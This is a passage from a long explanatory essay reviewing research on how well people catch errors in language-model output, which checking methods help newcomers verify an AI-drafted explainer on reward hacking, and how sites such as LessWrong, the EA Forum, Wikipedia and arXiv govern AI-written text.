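The best result comes from students judging work in their own subject. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. The errors were GPT-5.1's own, and it made the same two mistakes in most of 100 attempts when it received the questions as images.

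Of the 38 students, 36 rejected the wrong mechanics solution and 34 rejected the wrong one on electricity and magnetism, a hit rate of 92 per cent. They also rejected right solutions 16 times out of 76, a false alarm rate of 21 per cent. The students caught nearly all the errors, and they doubted right solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones. These results seem more encouraging than Deutsch and Oca's conclusion that engineering students don't reliably detect a model's errors. But the students saw only two wrong solutions, both on basic concepts that courses in these subjects drill into students.

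Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate in judging the four solutions. There was weaker evidence that students who were more confident of spotting errors also did worse. Frequent users may have grown more trusting of AI, or students who find physics hard may use AI more.

People who know something about a subject can still miss many errors. In a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, an early version of ChatGPT answered programming questions from Stack Overflow, and more than half of its answers were incorrect. As Deutsch and Oca summarise it, participants failed to notice the errors nearly 40 per cent of the time. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct ones by people, because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. The error rate of that early version is now only of historical interest, but the reasons participants gave for their preference could apply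 to any well-written mistake.

Specialists can also leave an error uncorrected when the correct answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Teachers were randomly assigned to see either four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8, or one, which made it 2. They were also randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5.

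A teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that this distance was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, teachers ended up nearly 2 points away under either label, with no reliable difference between the labels.

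The AI label mattered modestly, and only for harsh grades. The existing grade seems to have mattered much more, since teachers stopped well short of the fair grade no matter who had supposedly given the 5. People editing a model's draft may also correct too little. For example, a newcomer may see that "always" is too strong and change it to "usually", when the paper supports only "can". All the participants were teachers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people without teaching experience would have done worse.

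*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experienced tutors with non-tutors on the same material. The 95 participants judged whether tutors had responded well to students. Versions of GPT-4 trained for this task, which were up to 88 per cent accurate, gave advice with explanations. People with the advice did better than people without it, but not as well as GPT-4 alone. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently and gained from doing so, especially when it was right. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice.

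Experience made tutors more willing to disagree, which is usually a mistake when the adviser is good, but this doesn't mean it made them worse judges. The physics students also raised many false alarms, but they caught almost every error. Knowledge seems to help most when a statement conflicts with something the reader has learned thoroughly, as the wrong physics solutions did. It helps less when the reader must judge something that has no settled answer, or when an existing grade or draft has already suggested an answer.

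The four faults in the reward-hacking explainer differ in the same way. A specialist who has read the paper by Skalse and colleagues will probably question the word "always", but might miss the shift between two senses of "reward hacking", because specialists use the term in both senses.

### When doubting makes the answer worse

Whether people should act on their doubts depends on how accurate the model is. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *a* be the model's accuracy, *H* the reader's hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. If the reader switches to the other answer whenever they doubt the model's, then

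reader's accuracy = *a* × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*) × *H*

This beats accepting everything only if *H* ÷ *F* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). A reader must be more than three times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one if the model is right 75 per cent of the time, and more than nine times as likely if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

The physics students were about 4.4 times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a right one. If they rejected answers at the same rates on questions with two possible answers, they would improve on any model that was right less than about 81 per cent of the time. The same students would lower the accuracy of a model that was right 90 per cent of the time to about 80 per cent.

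This helps to explain why people and models together often do no better than the model alone. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model that got 75 per cent right by itself. The half who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73 per cent right, which may differ from the model's score only by chance. The other half got 69 per cent right. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Performance fell on tasks that involved making decisions and rose on tasks that involved creating content.

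An experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 seemed to show that questioning a model carefully lets people do better than either they or the model would alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more messages with the model were more likely to end up wrong. The conversations may have done no harm, since harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the pattern fits a simpler explanation of the gains, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't. A newcomer who has read about reward hacking for three weeks knows few such things.

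Unlike most of these participants, a writer who doubts a sentence in a draft can look it up before deciding it is wrong. A false alarm then takes only a few minutes to resolve, so a newcomer can question many more sentences. False alarms become a problem again if the newcomer deletes or reverses whatever sounds odd without checking.

### Judging one's own work

People decide when to stop checking partly by how well they think they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and let them use AI. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that a second experiment, with 452 people, also found that AI users overestimated their scores.

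*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes research in which people who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "a very striking effect" and suggests that technical knowledge of AI doesn't teach people how to work with it well.

In a 1999 study cited in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), Kruger and Dunning found that the weakest quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that AI removes one of the things that used to correct such overestimates. The faults in a novice's essay normally give both the writer and the readers some idea of what the writer knows. With a model's help, a novice can produce an essay that reads like an expert's while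 knowing no more than before.

Nobody in these experiments wrote an article, and overestimating a test score is different from overestimating an article's accuracy. But the danger for a newcomer is similar, because the better a draft looks, the sooner they are likely to feel they have finished checking it.

### Why errors go unnoticed

Psychologists have long known that people take ease of reading as a sign of learning or truth. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* sums up several of these findings as "fluency feels like understanding". *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a related effect, in which instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. The effect is strongest in novices. Someone who struggles through a dense paper on reward hacking knows that they may have misunderstood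 it, but someone who reads a smooth summary of the same paper has no difficulty to alert them.

The detection experiments are consistent with this account but don't directly test it. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations, and Friedman and colleagues compared longer answers with shorter ones. Neither experiment compared fluent errors with clumsy ones. The explanations may have persuaded people because they read well or because they contained reasons. Kim and colleagues do cite research showing that people find explanations compelling even when they contain very little information.

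Readers also need some knowledge that an error would contradict. The physics students could compare GPT-5.1's answer with what they remembered from a course. A freelancer with no legal training had no comparable knowledge for a question about hearsay, so a wrong answer felt much like a right one. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants, who had been reading about a medical condition, found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Without medical training, it is hard to know which details would count against an answer.

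Earlier correct answers make this worse. Another participant, unable to follow a legal question, leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". As a policy this was perfectly sensible, and it would have scored 75 per cent. It is also the use of track records that Goldman recommends to novices. But someone who follows it accepts every wrong answer along with the right ones, and has less reason to question the model each time it turns out to be right. (These experiments don't show trust growing in this way, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never learned which answers were right, and Recchia and colleagues simply told theirs that the model was usually correct.)

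### Are the experiments fair to readers?

Researchers planted many of these errors, and real ones may look different. This is a fair criticism of Friedman and colleagues' experiment, because current models seldom reason their way to one conclusion and then state the opposite. It also applies to Liu and colleagues' assistant, which was instructed to defend its false claims.

People also missed errors that nobody had planted, such as GPT-4's own wrong answers about law and surgery. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. They rejected only one of its 34 right answers. That gives a hit rate of 31 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, though there were far too few cases for these rates to be precise. These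 people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they rarely disagreed with ChatGPT.

Another concern is that the models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are old. Hit rates may go out of date more slowly than error rates, because they depend on readers as well as models, but they could fall if the errors that remain in newer models are harder to see. In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the model's answers were wrong. Readers who rarely meet an error may check less carefully than those who meet one every few minutes.

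Participants also had little at stake. Kim and colleagues paid theirs $3.75 for about 15 minutes, and wrong answers did not affect their reputations. A newcomer who publishes under their own name has more reason to be careful. Care would probably have helped with the contradictions, which anyone could have found by reading slowly. Being careful helped Recchia and colleagues' participants much less. They spent 20 minutes on each question, and their final answers were still no more accurate than GPT-4's.

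In one respect, these experiments make readers look better at spotting errors than they are. Kim, Friedman, Recchia, Deutsch and their colleagues all asked people to judge particular answers, which hints that some might be wrong. A newcomer rereading a finished draft gets no such hint about any sentence. The experiments also didn't test whether people notice omissions, so they don't show how many would notice that an explainer of reward hacking never mentions Turner's objection.

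## Whether checking methods can make up for missing knowledge

Newcomers who can't recognise an error by reading may still find it by following a procedure. They can check the warehouse-robot study with a title search, which requires no knowledge of the field. The explainer's other three faults are harder to find. The table shows estimates of what a careful newcomer would find with each method, based on how the method works.

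| Method | Invented paper | "Always" instead of "can" | Misused term | Missing objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the draft into single claims | Lists it for checking | Isolates the claim | May hide it | No |
| Opening each source | Yes | Yes, with careful reading | No | No |
| Seeing what others say about a source | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Asking a second model | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
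| Asking a specialist | Only if they look it up | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Deleting what can't be checked | Yes | Only if the newcomer doubts it | No | No |

### Splitting the draft and opening the sources

Listing claims one at a time keeps a reader from approving a false claim because it shares a sentence with a true one. For example, a draft might say that Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and proved that imperfect rewards always make a system worse. A newcomer who confirms the first claim may approve the whole sentence, including the second claim, which is false. If the claims are listed separately, the newcomer needs to find evidence for each one.

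Splitting the draft into separate claims can hide the misused term, though. Each claim about reward hacking can be right in one of the term's two senses, so each passes when the newcomer checks it alone, even though combining them is a mistake.

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how well people check a model's answers against a source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people three articles about threatened animals, with answers a model had supposedly extracted from them, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked out, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The published averages imply roughly these rates:

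| What people could consult | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs from it | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| A model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People who had the article or the paragraphs caught most of the errors, even though they weren't wildlife experts. But many of the errors, such as "Alberta" in place of "Scotland", were obvious once they found the right passage. An error such as "always" in place of "can" is easier to miss. People also judged short answers more accurately than lists and summaries. This indirectly supports splitting a draft, although summaries may be harder to judge for other reasons.

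Many people never open the sources a chatbot cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users used references more than users of the other chatbots studied, but hovered over them only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent. Most users were still satisfied with the answers.

### Leaving the page to see what others say

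Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website mainly by leaving it to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who studied how fact-checkers work, called this "lateral reading". The SIFT method teaches it in four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that fact-checkers do much better than novices and that lessons in lateral reading make people more accurate, but that learners still rely on weak signs of credibility.

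Newcomers who read laterally look beyond the claims in their own draft. They may find the post about the rival meanings of "reward hacking", and perhaps Turner's essay, but they would still have to notice that what they read conflicts with their draft.

Searching without such training can backfire. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged popular news articles, some of them false. In the first, people encouraged to search online were 19 per cent more likely to rate a false article as true. In the second, each person judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had believed it changed to false. In three of the five experiments,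 searching clearly raised belief in true articles too, so part of its effect was to make people more likely to believe any article they checked.

The fifth experiment recorded people's searches. Those who saw unreliable sites in their results became more likely to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable sites did not. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for that phrase returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, but searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

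An earlier experiment, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, found that searching reduced false beliefs on average. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed the data from Aslett and colleagues and found that how people searched affected their beliefs more than whether they searched. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that prompting people to correct for the narrowness of their own searches did little good, but that people revised their beliefs more when the search engine or chatbot returned broader results.

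A newcomer should therefore avoid pasting a model's sentence into a search engine. Searching for "Why AI systems want reward" tends to bring up pages that assume they do, while "do AI systems want reward?" is more likely to turn up Turner's objection. The danger is probably smaller than in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which mostly used fresh news stories that unreliable sites had copied from one another.

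Searching may also teach people to check later claims. Churina and colleagues had 961 people judge news claims. People who used an AI fact-checking system judged about 84 per cent correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people who searched for themselves and 59 per cent for people who had only read unrelated news. Ten days later, everyone who returned judged new claims without the system. The searchers scored 77 per cent and the other groups about 60 per cent. However, only 46 per cent of the searchers came back, compared with 67 to 75 per cent of the others, and those who did may have been the most motivated. The researchers also added the search group in a later phase, so it may have differed from the other groups from the start.

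### Asking several models for the same reference

Two models that invent references will rarely invent the same one, because there are so many possible titles. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested whether agreement between models could therefore identify real references. Ten models from seven developers, without web search, supplied references on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. Some requests were for foundational works and others for recent ones, and each model received each request three times.

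The models produced 69,557 citations. A program looked for each in three catalogues and scored the closest match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Naser counted the 40,529 citations that scored at least 80 as real. The rate of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a higher rate than the older Haiku 3.5. By topic, the rate was lowest for AI, at 26.6 per cent, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1 per cent. It was 74.1 per cent for requests for recent works and 55.0 per cent for requests for foundational ones.

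Agreement between models made a large difference.

| Number of models that gave the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6 per cent matched a real work. Repeating a request to one model helped in a similar way. Titles that appeared in only one of three attempts matched a real work 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for titles that appeared in two or more.

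These figures probably overstate what agreement adds. Of the citations that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3 per cent scored between 65 and 79. In a sample of 75 citations in that range, a model with web search judged 71 to be genuine. Many "hallucinated" citations were therefore real papers with garbled details, and a garbled title will usually look as if only one model gave it. Some requests also asked the models to choose from a list of real papers. If the agreement figures include those requests, the models agreed partly because they had all received the same list.

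Naser also trained a program to recognise hallucinated citations from their wording alone. Given one real and one hallucinated citation, it ranked them correctly about 88 per cent of the time. The hallucinated ones tended to list fewer authors, but the average difference was too small for a newcomer to use by eye. Naser also concludes that models hallucinate citations only when people ask for them. This goes beyond the evidence, because the test instructed the models not to cite anything, and they complied.

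Naser tested small and mid-sized models, and leading models now rarely invent references. A newcomer can also find out whether a paper exists with one search, which is quicker than asking three assistants. Relying on agreement would also favour famous papers, because the real works the models cited had far more citations than is typical in their fields. But a lack of agreement can be a useful warning. If only one assistant mentions the warehouse-robot study, the newcomer should look for that study first.

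### Why models can agree and still be wrong

Three assistants may all name the paper by Skalse and colleagues and misreport it. Their agreement is good evidence that the paper exists but much weaker evidence about what it proves. Whether the paper proves that imperfect rewards always make a system worse is a yes-or-no question, so any two assistants that get it wrong will agree. They may also get it wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the abstract's first sentence, which mentions "poor performance".

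Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models will accept the same 4 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both will accept the same 8.8 per cent, more than twice as many.

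In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true opposite, so they contained far more falsehoods than most drafts do. Choosing models from different families barely helped. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

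Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between nine models, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Nee and colleagues found that seven models were equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. The most popular answer was right 88.6 per cent of the time, but the best single model was right 95.3 per cent of the time, so a newcomer would have done better to ask that model than to take a vote. Using more accurate models may not prevent shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to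 share more of them.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to hard multiple-choice science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. Repetition exposed many invented references in Naser's study because they changed from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't expose a misconception that the model repeats each time.

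Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that requires no knowledge of the subject. The user asks a model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. A newcomer could ask in one chat whether optimising an imperfect reward always makes a system worse, and in another whether it sometimes doesn't. But the test won't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

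### When a model explains its verdict

An assistant asked to check a claim usually gives reasons as well as a verdict, and people may follow those reasons even when the reasons are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people difficult claims to check. People were right 59 per cent of the time with no help, 73 per cent with passages from Wikipedia and 74 per cent with ChatGPT's explanations. Checking a claim took one minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

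Although the averages were similar, people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse than people who read the passages when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong. They were right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who read the passages. People given both were right on 43 per cent of those claims, which was still worse than with the passages alone.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent when its single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when the explanation had been right. At those rates, asking for both sides improves accuracy overall only if the model is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The method makes more sense for a disputed question such as Turner's, where the newcomer wants to know the arguments, than for a publication date.

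DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not, on average, improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. They showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans and measured the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines, but was unsure about 65 per cent of the true ones and called another 20 per cent false. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them.

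Both experiments used GPT-3.5, and current models would make far fewer of these mistakes. But the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that people are still inclined to accept a bad explanation. Participants who saw a model's explanation accepted 86.5 per cent of answers, although only about 70 per cent were right. They trusted the AI behind the answers more than other groups did, but they didn't trust the explanations more than those groups trusted the article or paragraphs.

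Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone asks an assistant for a neutral assessment, though it is a fair reason to avoid asking "Why is this true?", which also asks for a justification.

A newcomer can ask the second model for evidence instead of a verdict, for example by asking it to quote the sentence in which Skalse and colleagues prove the claim. The newcomer can then search the paper for that sentence. If it isn't there, or contains "can" instead of "always", the newcomer can see the problem without trusting either model. This fits the finding that people did better with passages, though neither experiment tested such a request.

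### Asking a specialist and deleting what remains

A specialist is the most likely to supply the missing objection, because they know what an explainer of reward hacking usually includes. The closest evidence in these experiments comes from DeVerna and colleagues, who gave another group fact-checks written by people. That group's ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 18 points. Fact-checkers aren't specialists, though, and reading a finished verdict on a headline is easier than using someone's comments to repair a draft.

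Specialists may miss errors that a search would catch. Naser cites audits that found hallucinated references in conference papers after several expert reviewers had missed them. A newcomer should therefore check the references before asking a specialist for help.

It also makes sense to ask a reviewer "What would you expect a piece on this to mention?" before sending the draft. The Greek teachers corrected an existing grade too little, which suggests that seeing a finished text may limit what a reviewer changes. An open question avoids this problem and takes only a few minutes to answer. Goldman's tests may help the newcomer decide whom to ask.

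A newcomer can delete claims they doubt without a specialist's help, but they will remove true claims along with false ones. Suppose a draft explainer has 40 claims, two of them false, and the newcomer deletes every claim they reject. If they rejected claims at the same rates as people who saw three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, they would delete one or two false claims and about six true ones. The explainer would be more accurate but less informative. It could also become misleading if the newcomer cut "specialists still argue about this" because they couldn't confirm it.

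Deleting doubtful claims can't add an objection that the draft is missing, and writers don't delete terms they feel sure of. Deletion works best for details the piece doesn't need, such as the warehouse-robot study. When a claim matters, narrowing it to what the source supports usually loses less than deleting it.

### How many errors remain

Even good checking can leave a draft with errors, because small risks add up over many claims. Let *n* be the number of claims, *e* the share that are false and *d* the share of false claims that the writer catches and corrects. Then

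expected errors left = *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

and, if errors are independent,

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative and assume a draft of 40 claims.

| False claims at the start | Share caught | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.64 | 48% |

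The catch rates of 40 and 80 per cent are close to those implied for people given a model's explanation and people given three paragraphs from the source, respectively. On a draft with 5 per cent of its claims false, raising the catch rate from 40 to 80 per cent would cut the expected number of remaining errors by two thirds, but would still leave a one in three chance of publishing at least one false claim.

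A better model reduces *e*, but the newcomer may respond by checking less. In the last row, the error rate has fallen from 5 to 2 per cent, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, so the draft ends up with more errors than in the second row. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors lets through one in five, so if they stop checking, five times as many errors remain at the same error rate. The draft still improves if the model's error rate falls by more than a factor of five. Careful checkers therefore have the most to lose by relaxing. Someone who was catching only 40 per cent of errors would have a better draft even without checking if *e* fell from 5 per cent to below 3.

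*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to check its answer against other sources. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported double-checking answers only moderately often, and 38.9 per cent said that high stakes prompted them to do so. These findings suggest that people may check less as their assistant improves, but neither shows this change in the same people.

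Checking also takes time. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who were given passages spent two and a half minutes on each claim. At that rate, 40 claims would take an hour and 40 minutes. LessWrong's minimum of sixteen minutes for the 800-word explainer would be enough to check about six. A newcomer with limited time could start with the claims the argument depends on and delete minor ones that would take long to confirm.

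Errors in a real draft are rarely independent. If the newcomer has misunderstood what "reward hacking" means, several sentences may be wrong. For the same expected number of errors, such clusters make an error-free draft more likely, but a draft with any errors will contain more of them. Checking also catches some kinds of error more often than others. A newcomer may find nearly every invented paper and almost none of the misused terms, so an average catch rate of 80 per cent can leave the most serious errors in place. The formulas count only false claims that appear in the draft, so *n* doesn't include the missing objection.

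Knowledge still matters once people decide to check. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who knew more about chatbots didn't verify answers more often than others, but were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they were better at judging what they found.

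## Where help becomes ghostwriting

A newcomer could check every claim in an explainer and still publish a text that a model mostly wrote. Ghostwriting means presenting a text as one's own when much of its wording or thought came from someone or something else. People who argue about it often confuse who chose the words with who did the thinking and who is responsible for the result. A writer can put a model's argument into their own words, or give a model a complete argument and let it choose the words. Either way, the writer publishes the piece under their own name and is responsible for it.

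### Words, thinking and responsibility

| Kind of help | Who chooses the words | Who does the thinking | What the writer answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a concept | The writer | Partly the model | Whether the explanation was right |
| Finding sources | The writer | The writer, if they read the sources | Whether the sources exist and support the claims |
| Criticising a draft | The writer | Both | Whether the objections they accepted are sound |
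| Tidying sentences | Both | The writer | Whether the meaning survived |
| Drafting paragraphs | Mostly the model | Depends on how full the writer's notes were | Every claim and emphasis in them |
| Writing the whole | The model | Mostly the model | Everything |

Writers have long had these kinds of help from other people. An editor who rewrites a clumsy paragraph normally leaves the argument alone and asks the author when the meaning is unclear. A research assistant finds facts that the author then puts into words. A speechwriter may supply the words and much of the thinking, but audiences know that politicians employ speechwriters, and the politician still has to defend the speech in the next interview. Readers of a forum post, however, usually assume that the person named on it wrote it.

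Human helpers can also account for their work. If a figure in an article turns out to be wrong, the author can ask the research assistant where it came from, and an assistant who made it up may lose their job. A model will also generate an explanation if asked, but that explanation may be invented too.

### What the current rules forbid

LessWrong's March 2026 rule requires authors to put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. Text counts as LLM output if a model wrote it, even if a person edited it afterwards, or if a person wrote it and a model edited it substantially. Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited doesn't count. Neither do facts, arguments and examples that the author found or developed with a model's help, unless the author borrows the model's language.

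The announcement explains "substantially" only with "We'll know it when we see it". In the discussion, a moderator said that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences or propose moving a section, but that rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy editing. A program scores each post and automatically rejects those above a threshold. The moderators lowered this threshold and began applying it to established users as well as new ones. They also warned new users that a post made up mostly of labelled blocks would probably not get approved, so in practice newcomers need to write their first post themselves.

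The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, first relied on authors to disclose model-written text at the top of their posts. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, explain why the moderators dropped this approach after two months. Some authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort generated text under a note claiming they had substantially edited it and endorsed it.

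Since July 2026, the forum has instead run every post through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Depending on the score, a post gets no label or one marking it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators use these broad bands because they don't want to rely on Pangram being completely accurate, and they expect some posts with a little AI text to get no label. Authors can check a draft's label before publishing and dispute it. The policy also recommends, but does not require, that authors verify any statistics a model finds for them, and no label shows whether they did.

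In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Its previous rule covered only new articles generated from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use models for translation.

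Wikipedia's readers are supposed to rely on the sources an article cites, not on one person's testimony, so its ban on model wording has a different justification from LessWrong's. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models says that generated text often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies. It also warns, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, that models may change a text so that its sources no longer support it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was also worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

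The preprint server arXiv is more concerned with whether authors check a model's output. The Next Web reports that researchers may still use models for drafting, editing and analysis. But in May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check. Such evidence includes invented references and remarks the model left in the text, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative figures with real ones. 404 Media quotes Dietterich as saying that when a paper contains such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

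According to Tay, authors returning from a ban must also get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it on arXiv. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can apply for reinstatement after the year, and only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so a person can be banned for a year because of a colleague's references. If a paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and discipline whoever posted it.

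The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations in January (ICMJE, 2026). According to Journal Metrics, the section bars AI tools from being authors and requires authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. Authors remain responsible for the content.

To see how much these rules differ, suppose the newcomer writes the reward-hacking explainer in two ways. In one version, every sentence is the newcomer's own, but the facts come unchecked from a model, including the invented warehouse-robot study. In the other, a model writes the prose from notes that the newcomer has carefully checked. (arXiv and medical journals seldom publish beginners' explainers, so their rows show only how the same rules would apply.)

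| Where it appears | Own words, unchecked facts | Model's words, checked facts |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Not model output, though moderators may reject it as poor | Must go in a labelled block |
| EA Forum | No label, but against the forum's advice | Labelled, if the detector recognises it |
| English Wikipedia | Breaks rules on sourcing, not the rule on models | Prohibited |
| arXiv | Risks a one-year ban | Allowed, if the author reports significant use |
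| Medical journals | Authors answer for the invented study | Allowed, if disclosed |

The forums' rules on models are stricter about the second version, even though it is more accurate, while arXiv's are stricter about the first. Both approaches suit their readers, since people go to a forum partly to find out what other people think, while researchers may build on a paper's results without caring who phrased them. A newcomer who follows one site's rules may therefore still break another's.

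### Three disputed cases

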